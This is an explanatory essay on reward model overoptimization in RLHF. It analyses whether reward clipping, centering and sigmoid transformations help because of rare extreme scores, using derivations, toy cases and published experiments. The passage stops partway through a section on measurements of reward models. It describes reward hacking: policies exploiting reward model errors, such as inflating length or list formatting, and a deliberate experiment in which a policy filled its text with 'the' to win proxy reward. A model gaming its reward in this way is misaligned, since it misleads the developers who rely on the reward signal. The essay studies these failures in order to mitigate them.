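# Do clipped, centered and sigmoid-transformed rewards show that reward model overoptimization comes from a few extreme scores?

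## Overoptimization, the reward transformations and three explanations

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train language models on human preferences. A developer trains one network, the reward model, to score responses, then trains a language model to earn high scores from it. After a while, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. Some simple remedies leave the reward model alone and change only its scores before training uses them, by cutting off high scores, subtracting a reference score, or squashing scores into the range from 0 to 1. When such a change helps, that alone doesn't show that the damage came from a few responses with extremely high scores they did not deserve, because other faults in the reward model might respond to the same treatment.

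### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Overoptimization of a learned reward model arises in the RLHF part, where answers can't simply be checked and a learned score stands in for human judgment.

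A reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by a single number. To collect its training data, annotators read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model then links scores to choices. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻,

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

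Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data cannot determine the zero point. A raw score of 6 may therefore mark an excellent response to one prompt and a mediocre response to another.

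The labels are noisy too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent, and the paper's own reward models reached about the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Reward models therefore often make mistakes on ordinary pairs of responses before any reinforcement learning starts.

The language model that enters reinforcement learning is called the base policy. A policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the model's probability distribution over responses. Training samples a response, scores it, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm, PPO, also trains a second network, the critic, to predict reward, and each update depends on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. GRPO, a later algorithm, has no critic and instead compares several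 responses to the same prompt.

Both usually come with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Coste and colleagues write the penalized reward of a response as

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over responses from the trained policy is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is zero while the two policies agree and grows as they part.

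### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. It stands in for the gold reward, a better measure of quality such as human judgment or a stronger evaluator. Since human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They could then optimize a language model against a small reward model and measure the gold score at every stage.

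The resulting plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The proxy curve keeps climbing. The gold curve climbs with it for a while, more slowly, then reaches a peak and comes down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fit the gold curve under reinforcement learning by

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b moves the peak outward. (The formula probably fails very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.) Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, also produces a rise and a fall.

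Overoptimization occurs past the peak in gold reward, where proxy reward keeps rising but gold reward falls. Before the peak, the proxy already overstates the improvement, but training is still worth doing. The distinction matters because some kinds of error can make the proxy overstate the improvement without ever making gold reward fall.

### What the transformations do to a score

The simplest change is a fixed ceiling, min(r, c), which replaces every score above a limit c by c. A second kind of clipping takes its limits from training itself:

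clip(r, μ − s, μ + s),

with μ the running mean of the scores and s their running standard deviation. Its limits can rise when the policy's scores rise, so it restrains a single unusual response more reliably than it restrains a steady climb. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare it with two normalizations, (r − μ)/s and (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), where r_min and r_max are the running minimum and maximum. With the running values held fixed, these only shift and rescale the scores, and an outlier stays as far out, relative to the others, as it was.

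Centering subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, giving r − r_ref. This removes the arbitrary zero point but does not bound the reward or change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

Preference As Reward (PAR), the proposal of Fu and colleagues, passes the centered score through a sigmoid and averages over M reference responses from the base policy:

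(1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref^m), for m = 1 to M.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the average probability that the new response would win against a reference response, according to the reward model's own scores. The log-sigmoid-centered transformation (LSC) of Wang and colleagues takes the logarithm of that probability for a single reference value:

log σ(r − r_ref).

The two methods choose their references differently. PAR uses ordinary samples from the base policy. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference, so a centered score of zero means a good response. For harmlessness, they used variations on a stock refusal.

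The table shows the result of applying each formula to five centered scores. The reference score of 0, ceiling of 5, running mean of 0 and running standard deviation of 3 are illustrative.

| Transformation | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Fixed ceiling, min(r, 5) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Clipping to μ ± s | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PAR, one reference | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.999994 |
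| LSC | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.000006 |

Under both PAR and LSC, raising the centered score from 4 to 12 adds only about 0.018 to the reward. Raising it from −2 to 0 adds 0.38 under PAR and 1.43 under LSC. The two differ at the lower end because PAR is bounded below by 0 as well as above by 1, so a terrible response gets almost the same reward as a bad one. LSC has an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound. Far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so LSC barely changes an unreasonably low score, and a centered score of −12 gives a reward of about −12.

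PAR and LSC are strictly monotone for any one prompt, so they preserve the order of the responses, but they change which policy is optimal in the penalized training. The ceiling and the clip create ties. In the table, the clip turns both 4 and 12 into 3, and the ceiling would make any two scores above 5 equal. A more radical option discards the size of the scores and rewards a response by its rank in a group, or by the share of reference responses that it beats. None of these operations corrects the reward model's errors, so an overrated response will still score at least as high as the responses ranked below it.

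Reinforcement learning researchers first used clipping and centering to stabilize learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive game reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that one learning rate could work for seven games with very different point scales. As a result, the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average reward so that a network predicting future reward does not have to learn a large constant first, and it traces the underlying theory to work by Blackwell in 1962. In one of its examples, centering changes the values to be predicted from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

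This history makes any later success harder to interpret. PPO's critic has to predict reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make this more difficult and the policy updates erratic. A bounded reward could help by avoiding these problems, regardless of what kinds of errors the reward model makes.

### Three explanations of the damage

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) also lists capping as a possible defence against reward hacking, the broader problem of earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. According to the paper, a cap can prevent extreme strategies that have a low probability and a high payoff, but it cannot prevent a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Closing its eyes earns the robot the same reward as cleaning the office, so a cap low enough to affect the trick would also affect the cleaning. The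 paper adds that the cap might have to apply to the total reward instead of the reward at each step. This is mostly not a concern in RLHF, where the reward model usually gives one score for a whole response.

The outlier explanation puts overoptimization on the first side of that division. It holds that a few responses have proxy scores far higher than their quality warrants, and that training leads the policy to produce them. Suppose that one response in a thousand scores 1,000 while the rest score between −2 and 4. That one response adds one point to the average reward, as much as raising every response's score by one point would. Capping scores at 5 reduces its contribution to 0.005. Amodei and colleagues describe the same danger for learned reward functions, which may have "pathologically high values" along at least one dimension.

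The top-ranking explanation is that the reward model separates bad responses from decent ones well enough but misorders the responses it ranks highest, so training pushes the policy toward the worse responses in that group. The sizes of the scores don't matter here, and all of them may lie between 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt. They think a learned reward model is unlikely to reliably distinguish a response that would beat a good reference 99 percent of the time from one that would beat it 99.9 percent of the time. This is a conjecture, though a reasonable one given how noisy the training labels are.

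Fu and colleagues claim that every reward model has a threshold above which its scores become unreliable and uninformative. This is consistent with the outlier explanation, which is right if only a few extreme responses ever cross the threshold. But if a trained policy crosses it on most prompts, the problem looks more like misordering among the highest-scoring responses.

In the broad-error explanation, the reward model's errors are spread across all responses. The model gives a small bonus for some feature, such as a list or extra length, to good and bad responses alike. If a list adds 0.3 to the score, a policy that turns every answer into a list gains 0.3 on average, and no single score stands out. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers may always be better within the reward model's training data, so the model scores length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening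 its answers past the point where length helps. Those answers are unusually long, but their scores need not be extreme.

Plain random error would not make the gold reward decline. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then raises the expected gold reward by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the gold reward and N is the variance of the noise. This fraction may be small, but it is always positive, so the gold curve never turns down. A decline requires either heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are more frequent than any exponential decay allows, or errors that depend on the content of the response. One reward model can have all three faults at once, and the practical question is which of them causes most of the harm.

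### What each explanation predicts

If outliers cause overoptimization, any bound below their scores should remove most of it. The exact level of the bound should matter little, because ordinary responses rarely reach it, and a plain ceiling should work about as well as a sigmoid. If overoptimization instead happens because the reward model ranks high-scoring responses in the wrong order, a bound helps only when it is low enough to flatten the differences among ordinary good responses, so tighter bounds should work better than looser ones. A sigmoid would then slow the decline but might not prevent it, because it preserves the wrong order and still gives slightly more reward to the responses wrongly ranked higher.

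Bounding the reward should do the least to correct broad errors. A sigmoid is steepest at the reference score, where a bonus of 0.3 for using a list still raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.57. At a centered score of 4, the same bonus adds less than 0.005, but so does a real improvement of the same size.

If the outlier explanation is right, replacing scores with ranks within a group of responses should help a great deal, because a response that scores 1,000 then counts as only one place above the runner-up. If the top-ranking explanation is right, it should help very little, because ranks preserve the wrong order. Ranks also preserve the effect of a broad bonus wherever it is large enough to change the order of two similar responses. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a fall in gold reward there cannot depend on how large the winning score was, although a rare overrated response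 is still selected whenever it is sampled.

Win rates against fixed reference responses are a less clean test because they also cap the reward, which cannot rise once a response beats all of its references.

Transformed rewards are often smaller than raw ones, so a KL penalty of the same strength holds the policy closer to the base policy. A policy that has moved less may not have reached its peak gold reward yet, and the comparison at equal KL divergence controls for this. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty acted like early stopping in their experiments, with gold reward depending only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

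If the outlier explanation is right, the policy trained on bounded rewards should earn higher gold reward than the one trained on raw scores at the same KL divergence. Its lead should widen as KL divergence grows, because the raw-score policy has moved toward a few bad responses. The top-ranking explanation also allows a lead if flattening the top rewards redirects training toward prompts with poor responses, so this test can't separate the two explanations. If broad errors dominate, the two gold curves should roughly coincide, since both policies pick up the same flawed features at a similar rate. The test works best when only the transformation differs. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different optimization algorithms, because a policy can move far in directions that affect neither reward.

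## Theory: what each transformation does to the policy that training aims at

Some changes to the reward affect only how far the policy moves from the base policy along the same path, while others move it along a different path, toward different responses. An exact formula gives the best policy for any reward under the penalized objective used in RLHF, so we can work out which kind of change each transformation makes without training a model.

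### The formula for the optimal policy

Let u(x, y) be the reward after transformation, so that u is simply r when training uses the raw scores. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E_π[u(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(u(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes this formula from earlier work and uses it to build DPO, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

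*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* agree, so π* is the only maximizer.

The formula describes the policy that training aims at, but a real run may stop well short of it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that PPO and GRPO optimize approximations of this objective.

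Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₀|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₀|x)] × exp([u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₀)]/β).

So the only thing about the reward that matters is the difference between responses to the same prompt, divided by β.

### Centering, rescaling and the arbitrary zero point

Subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards, so the optimal policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. Centering alone therefore cannot change the policy that training aims at, but it can change the training process. Wang and colleagues note that it reduces the variance of policy updates.

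Rescaling the scores only changes the effective penalty weight. If training divides every score by s, the exponent becomes r/(sβ), which is what raw scores would give with a penalty weight of sβ. The two normalizations that Fu and colleagues tested are therefore equivalent to training on raw scores with a different penalty weight, as long as their running statistics stay fixed. In a real run those statistics change, and so does the effective penalty. For example, if scores have so far ranged from 0 to 2 and one response then scores 12, the range becomes six times as wide, so min-max normalization makes the effective penalty on every other response six times as strong.

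A sigmoid shrinks some score differences more than others, and the amount depends on the scores' zero point, which preference data don't determine. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 1 and 3. Another reward model could give them 6 and 8 and predict the same choices. Without centering, the sigmoid turns the first pair into 0.731 and 0.953, a difference of 0.22, and the second pair into 0.9975 and 0.9997, a difference of 0.002. Adding 5 to both scores therefore shrinks the incentive to prefer the better response by a factor of about 100, even though the added constant carries no information about which response is better.

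Wang and colleagues make the same objection to applying the log-sigmoid to uncentered scores. If the implied reference is too low for a prompt, the reward levels off while the responses are still poor. If it is too high, every response falls on the nearly straight part of the curve and the transformation does almost nothing. A fixed ceiling on raw scores has the same fault, because a limit of 5 may be far above the best response to one prompt and below the average response to another. Subtracting a reference score first solves the problem, so centering matters a great deal before a sigmoid or a ceiling, even though centering alone does not change the optimum.

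### Deriving LSC from the idea of a good response

Wang and colleagues did not choose the log-sigmoid for its shape. They started from a definition of the goal. Let G be a yes-or-no variable that records whether a response is good. A natural aim is to draw responses from the base policy on the condition that they are good, and Bayes' rule gives that distribution as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) P(G = 1 | x, y).

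To control how strongly training pursues the goal, they raised the last factor to the power 1/β. Setting the result beside the formula for the optimal policy shows which reward leads there. The factor exp(u/β) has to equal P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β), so

u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

They call a response good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward is log σ(r − r_ref), which is LSC.

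The derivation assumes that the reward model's win probabilities are right. If they are wrong, LSC favors responses that the reward model rates as likely to be good, whether or not they are. Either way, LSC changes how much a further gain in score raises a response's probability under the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, and set β = 1. Under raw scores, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by the odds of winning, up to a constant. The odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so the second response's multiplier is about 10 times the first's. Under LSC, the policy multiplies by the probability of winning instead, so the second multiplier is only about 1.01 times the first.

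The paper used penalty weights smaller than 1 in training, and smaller weights greatly widen the gap between the two results. For helpfulness, the settings in its appendix convert to β between about 0.09 and 0.29 for raw scores, and between about 0.02 and 0.14 for LSC. With these weights, the optimal policy would favour the second response by a factor of between 3,300 and more than 200 billion under raw scores, and between 1.07 and 1.56 under LSC. No finite training run would produce a 200-billion-fold shift, but the raw objective still strongly favours the second response because of a distinction that the reward model probably can't make.

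PAR behaves much like LSC at this end of the scale. It multiplies base probabilities by exp(P/β), where P is the probability of winning, so at β = 1 it also gives a factor of about 1.01. For two terrible responses, with win probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, LSC favours the better one by a factor of 10, about as much as raw scores do, while PAR favours it by a factor of 1.01.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar et al.) derives a general objective in terms of pairwise preferences, with ordinary RLHF and DPO as special cases. It then studies the version that uses the preference probability without transforming it. PAR has the same form as that version, except that the probability comes from a learned reward model.

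### How a bound limits the whole policy

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(u/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does Z(x), which is an average of such factors. The optimal policy therefore makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as the base policy does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1/β.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a more general form: if rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Subtracting one half from a reward between 0 and 1 puts it between −½ and ½ without changing the optimum, and the limit is again 1/β. A different bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about averages of bounded quantities, which *PoEM* (2026) applies to policies of this exponential form. For a reward between 0 and 1 it gives

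KL(π*‖π₀) ≤ 1/(8β²),

which is the tighter of the two whenever β is above 1/8. At β = 1, for example, the policy cannot move more than 0.125 nats, whatever the reward model's errors look like.

At the small penalties common in practice, these limits are loose. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005 by default, which puts the ceiling on KL divergence, 1/β, at 200 nats. For comparison, Song and colleagues measured between 27 and 69 nats in summarization models trained with DPO and a variant of it. This ceiling is therefore unlikely to have been what restrained the policy in PAR's experiments.

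But a sigmoid weakens optimization long before the policy reaches any limit. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so the difference between two transformed rewards is at most a quarter of the difference between the raw scores. Near the reference, where the slope is close to 1/4, PAR with a penalty weight of β behaves like raw training with a weight of 4β, even for responses with ordinary scores. LSC has a slope of 1/2 at the reference, so it behaves there like raw training with a weight of 2β.

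LSC also limits the KL divergence, although the limit of 1/β does not apply because LSC has no lower bound. With the reference at the 85th percentile, at least 15 percent of base-policy responses have a win probability of one half or more, so Z(x) is at least 0.15 × (1/2)^(1/β). Since LSC rewards are never positive, the KL divergence is at most −log Z(x), which is at most about 1.9 + 0.69/β.

A bounded reward does not protect the policy under every penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that training on the raw score r with the usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), has the same optimum as training on c − d exp(−r/β) with the reverse penalty, KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the base policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Here c and d are positive constants for the prompt. The second reward looks much like one designed to prevent overoptimization, since it preserves the order of the scores,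 rises more and more slowly as r increases, and never exceeds c.

### A toy case with one extreme score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The first is ordinary, with a base probability of 0.5 and a score of 0. The second is better, with a base probability of 0.4999 and a score of 2. The third is bad, but the reward model gives it a score of 12, and the base policy produces it once in 10,000 samples. Let the reference score be 0.

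With raw scores and β = 2, the three factors are 1, e¹ and e⁶. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.5, 1.359 and 0.040, which add up to 1.899. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 26.3 percent for the ordinary response, 71.5 percent for the better one and 2.1 percent for the bad one. The KL divergence is 0.20 nats.

The sigmoid turns the scores into 0.5, 0.881 and 0.999994. Reaching the same KL divergence of 0.20 nats now takes a much weaker penalty, with β at about 0.27, and the three responses get probabilities of 19.4, 80.6 and 0.025 percent. At this equal distance from the base policy, the raw-score policy makes the bad response 212 times as likely as the base policy does, while the sigmoid policy makes it only 2.5 times as likely. Song and colleagues warn that a small KL divergence still permits an enormous increase in the probability of a single rare response.

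The policies also differ in quality. Suppose the bad response has a gold reward of −10 and the other two responses have gold rewards equal to their scores. The average gold reward is then 1.00 for the base policy, 1.22 for the raw-score policy and 1.61 for the sigmoid policy.

With raw scores, a slightly weaker penalty makes the result far worse. At β = 1, the bad response has a probability of 80 percent and the average gold reward is −7.6. With the sigmoid at the same β, the bad response has a probability of only 0.013 percent. But the sigmoid policy has moved only 0.018 nats, compared with 6.9 nats for the raw-score policy, so most of its apparent advantage comes from having hardly trained.

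Comparing the policies at several matched levels of KL divergence is fairer. Each row uses a separate β for each policy, chosen so that both reach the KL divergence in the first column.

| KL divergence (nats) | β, raw scores | Bad response, raw scores | β, sigmoid | Bad response, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.1% | 0.27 | 0.025% |
| 0.41 | 1.7 | 5.2% | 0.16 | 0.04% |
| 0.83 | 1.5 | 11% | 0.023 | 3.4% |
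| 4.1 | 1.15 | 50% | 0.014 | 48% |

The bad response becomes likely again under the sigmoid when β is small enough, because it still has the highest reward. The sigmoid shrinks its lead over the better response from 10 to 0.119, but dividing that lead by a small β makes it large again. The two responses are equally likely at β of about 0.014, and at 0.01 the bad one has a probability of 97 percent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes how, for bounded rewards, the optimal policy approaches the one that maximizes reward alone as the penalty vanishes. A strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which response has the highest reward.

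At a KL coefficient of 0.005, the value in PAR's experiments, the optimal policy in this toy case would produce the bad response almost every time. If PAR limits overoptimization at such a weak penalty, it may do so because training never gets near the optimum. A smaller reward difference makes each update toward the bad response smaller, and a policy that rarely samples that response gets few updates that reinforce it. A real outlier could also be much rarer than one in 10,000, in which case β would have to be even smaller for the optimal policy to favor it.

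The sigmoid's advantage fades sooner in the toy case than it would in practice. The toy case has only one better response, so a policy that avoids the bad one can move at most about 0.69 nats, and any policy that moves further must give the bad one some probability. Real prompts have a vast number of acceptable responses, so a policy can improve much more while still avoiding the bad one.

A fixed ceiling can do better than the sigmoid here if it is low enough. With scores capped at 5, the bad response still ranks first, and at 0.20 nats it has a probability of 0.14 percent. With scores capped at 2, the bad response ties with the better one, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at the base policy's 1 to 4,999 however weak the penalty becomes. But choosing 2 requires knowing what score the good responses deserve.

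### A toy case with a bonus on many responses

Now suppose that 70 percent of the base policy's responses are plain, good answers that score 0, and 30 percent are worse answers formatted as lists that score 1. The reference score is again 0.

At β = 1, raw scores multiply the share of lists by e before normalization, so lists rise from 30 percent of responses to 0.3e/(0.7 + 0.3e), or 54 percent. The sigmoid reduces the difference in reward from 1 to 0.231, so lists rise only to 35 percent. Someone who compared the two runs at equal β would credit the sigmoid with preventing nearly four fifths of the increase.

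All of that benefit comes from weaker optimization. The raw-score policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.12 nats, and the sigmoid policy's is 0.006. There are only two kinds of response, and the reward is the same for all responses of a kind, so the share of lists determines both the policy and its KL divergence. The divergence grows as the share rises above 30 percent, so if the two policies have the same KL divergence, they are the same policy. Lowering β to 0.231 with the sigmoid brings lists back to 54 percent, and raising the penalty to about 4.3 when training on raw scores would have held them at 35 percent without a sigmoid.

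*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula that covers any such trait. If g is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others, the optimal policy changes the trait's frequency by

Cov(g, exp(u/β)) / Z(x),

with the covariance taken over responses from the base policy. For lists under raw scores this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1)/1.515, or 0.238, the same rise from 30 to 54 percent. The formula makes clear that a trait can spread without any outliers. It needs only to go along with higher rewards, and the sigmoid keeps the rewards in the same order.

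### Why equal KL divergence is the better comparison

At equal β, the sigmoid looks helpful in both toy cases, even though their errors are completely different. Such an improvement can't be used to distinguish outliers from broad errors, because a stronger KL penalty on raw scores might have worked just as well. Fu and colleagues report that raising the KL coefficient and lowering a ceiling on the reward had similar effects. At equal KL divergence, the sigmoid keeps its advantage in the case with one extreme score but loses it entirely in the case with lists. An advantage that remains at equal KL divergence is therefore evidence against an explanation based only on a uniform bonus.

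Policies trained on different rewards need different penalty weights to reach the same KL divergence, and the right weights aren't known in advance. In their helpfulness experiments, Wang and colleagues tried eight weights for each reward to compare LSC with raw scores across a range of distances from the base policy. LSC needed weights roughly two to four times smaller than raw scores did. They explain that, with the log-sigmoid, training stops increasing KL divergence to improve responses whose reward has already levelled off. Another approach is to adjust the penalty weight, β, during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on why a KL penalty may fail against heavy-tailed errors, describes this approach as common.

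Wrong ordering among high-scoring responses can still produce such a lead. With two prompts and two responses to each, for example, the centered scores might be −2 and 0 on the first prompt, where the reward model orders the responses correctly, and 3 and 5 on the second, where it orders them wrongly. Training on raw scores pushes equally hard on both prompts, since both differences are 2. The sigmoid pushes about nine times as hard on the first prompt as on the second, and LSC about 34 times. A policy trained on transformed rewards can therefore have the same average KL divergence over both prompts as the raw-score policy while making most of its changes where the reward model is right. It would earn a higher gold reward even though none of the scores is extreme. A bonus for lists could produce the same result if it went mainly to responses that already scored well.

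Capping the centered scores at 5 would change nothing on those two prompts, but in the toy case with the extreme score it achieves most of what the sigmoid does at 0.20 nats.

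## Theory and measurement: do reward models produce extreme scores?

The toy case with one extreme score assumed that a reward model would give 12 to a bad response and 2 to a better one. For the outlier explanation to hold, real reward models must make errors like that, and training must lead the policy to the responses they affect. The theory of what happens if reward models make such errors is well developed, but there is little evidence that they do, and most published measurements suggest that they don't.

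### How heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, splits the proxy reward of a response into two parts,

U = V + X,

where V is the quality of the response and X is the reward model's error. The result of training depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if

e^(sa) P(X > a) → ∞ as a → ∞, for every s > 0,

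which means that the chance of an error above a falls more slowly than any exponential. Student's t and the lognormal are heavy-tailed distributions, as is any power law, such as P(X > a) = a^(−3). The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

If a policy behaves like the base policy most of the time but produces errors larger than a with probability 10/a, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points. The table shows how much KL divergence this requires, in nats.

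| Chance of an error above a | KL divergence, a = 1,000 | KL divergence, a = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, a^(−3) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e^(−a) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | 5,000 | 5,000,​000 |

Under the power law, the same gain requires less KL divergence as a increases, because larger errors can produce that gain while occurring less often. The required divergence falls towards zero, even for a gain of 1,000 points. For the original gain, it settles at 10 nats with exponential error and rises from 5,000 to 5 million nats with normal error.

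Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy this close to the base policy can't be much better than it if quality is light-tailed, because average quality approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Some policies therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in quality. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proof doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. Heavy-tailed scores also make Z(x), the sum in the formula for the optimal policy, infinite for every penalty strength β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

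Training may never reach such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, and that quality might then improve too. To test whether the failure could happen at all, they trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the gold reward and deliberately added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable, with a few too many uses of "the". Later, the word filled the responses and the proxy reward passed one billion. They add that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

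Independent light-tailed error does much less damage. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the quality V, the second factor favours responses with large errors but doesn't affect their average quality. The policy selects for quality as strongly as it would without error, and the error only increases the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' case of independent normal noise, with variance 1 for quality and 4 for error, quality rises by 2 points at a KL divergence of 10 nats and by 4 at 40 nats. The gain in quality is always a fifth of the gain in proxy reward.

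Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with independent quality and error, for n up to 65,536. Quality had twice the standard deviation of error, except in the one case with Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance. With normal error, quality kept rising up to the largest n. With lognormal or Student's t error, quality rose and then fell, and in five of the six cases the decline began at an n between about 100 and 1,000. With Lévy error, quality never rose noticeably above the base average.

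*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. As n grows, quality approaches the limit if the error is normal, but eventually returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed. With Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, quality levels off between the two. The return to the base average can be too slow to observe. In the paper's simulations with n up to 512, Student's t error with 30 degrees of freedom caused no decline, even though it is heavy-tailed.

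### Bounding each response's reward

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart because a rare response cannot add much to the average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a policy 0.01 nats from the base policy can gain at most about 0.07. PAR keeps rewards within this range. LSC and a fixed ceiling have no lower bound, but they also prevent this failure because it depends only on the upper tail. Centering alone does not prevent it because it leaves the upper tail unbounded.

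The bound has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn against an objective that applies the sigmoid to the average reward and then subtracts a KL penalty. Suppose that ordinary responses score 0 and one response in 100,000 scores 1,000,000. The average score is then 10, and its sigmoid is 0.99995, close to the maximum of 1. Applying the sigmoid to each response before averaging gives 0.500005, barely above the 0.5 for ordinary responses. Under the first objective, a policy with a few enormous scores can improve almost only by lowering its KL divergence, so the best policies behave like the base policy nearly everywhere and have about the same quality. PAR also takes an average, but it does so over reference responses after applying the sigmoid, so each response's reward stays between 0 and 1.

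Bounding the reward has a drawback when quality itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward stopped changing beyond some limit. This seems less of a problem for chat responses, since few are a thousand times as good as an ordinary good one.

### What the scores of two reward models look like

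If reward models make heavy-tailed errors, the theory gives a good reason to bound rewards. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models that did reasonably well on a standard benchmark: a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They could not observe the errors directly, so they examined the scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors would make the scores heavy-tailed too, unless quality also had heavy tails that cancelled them out.

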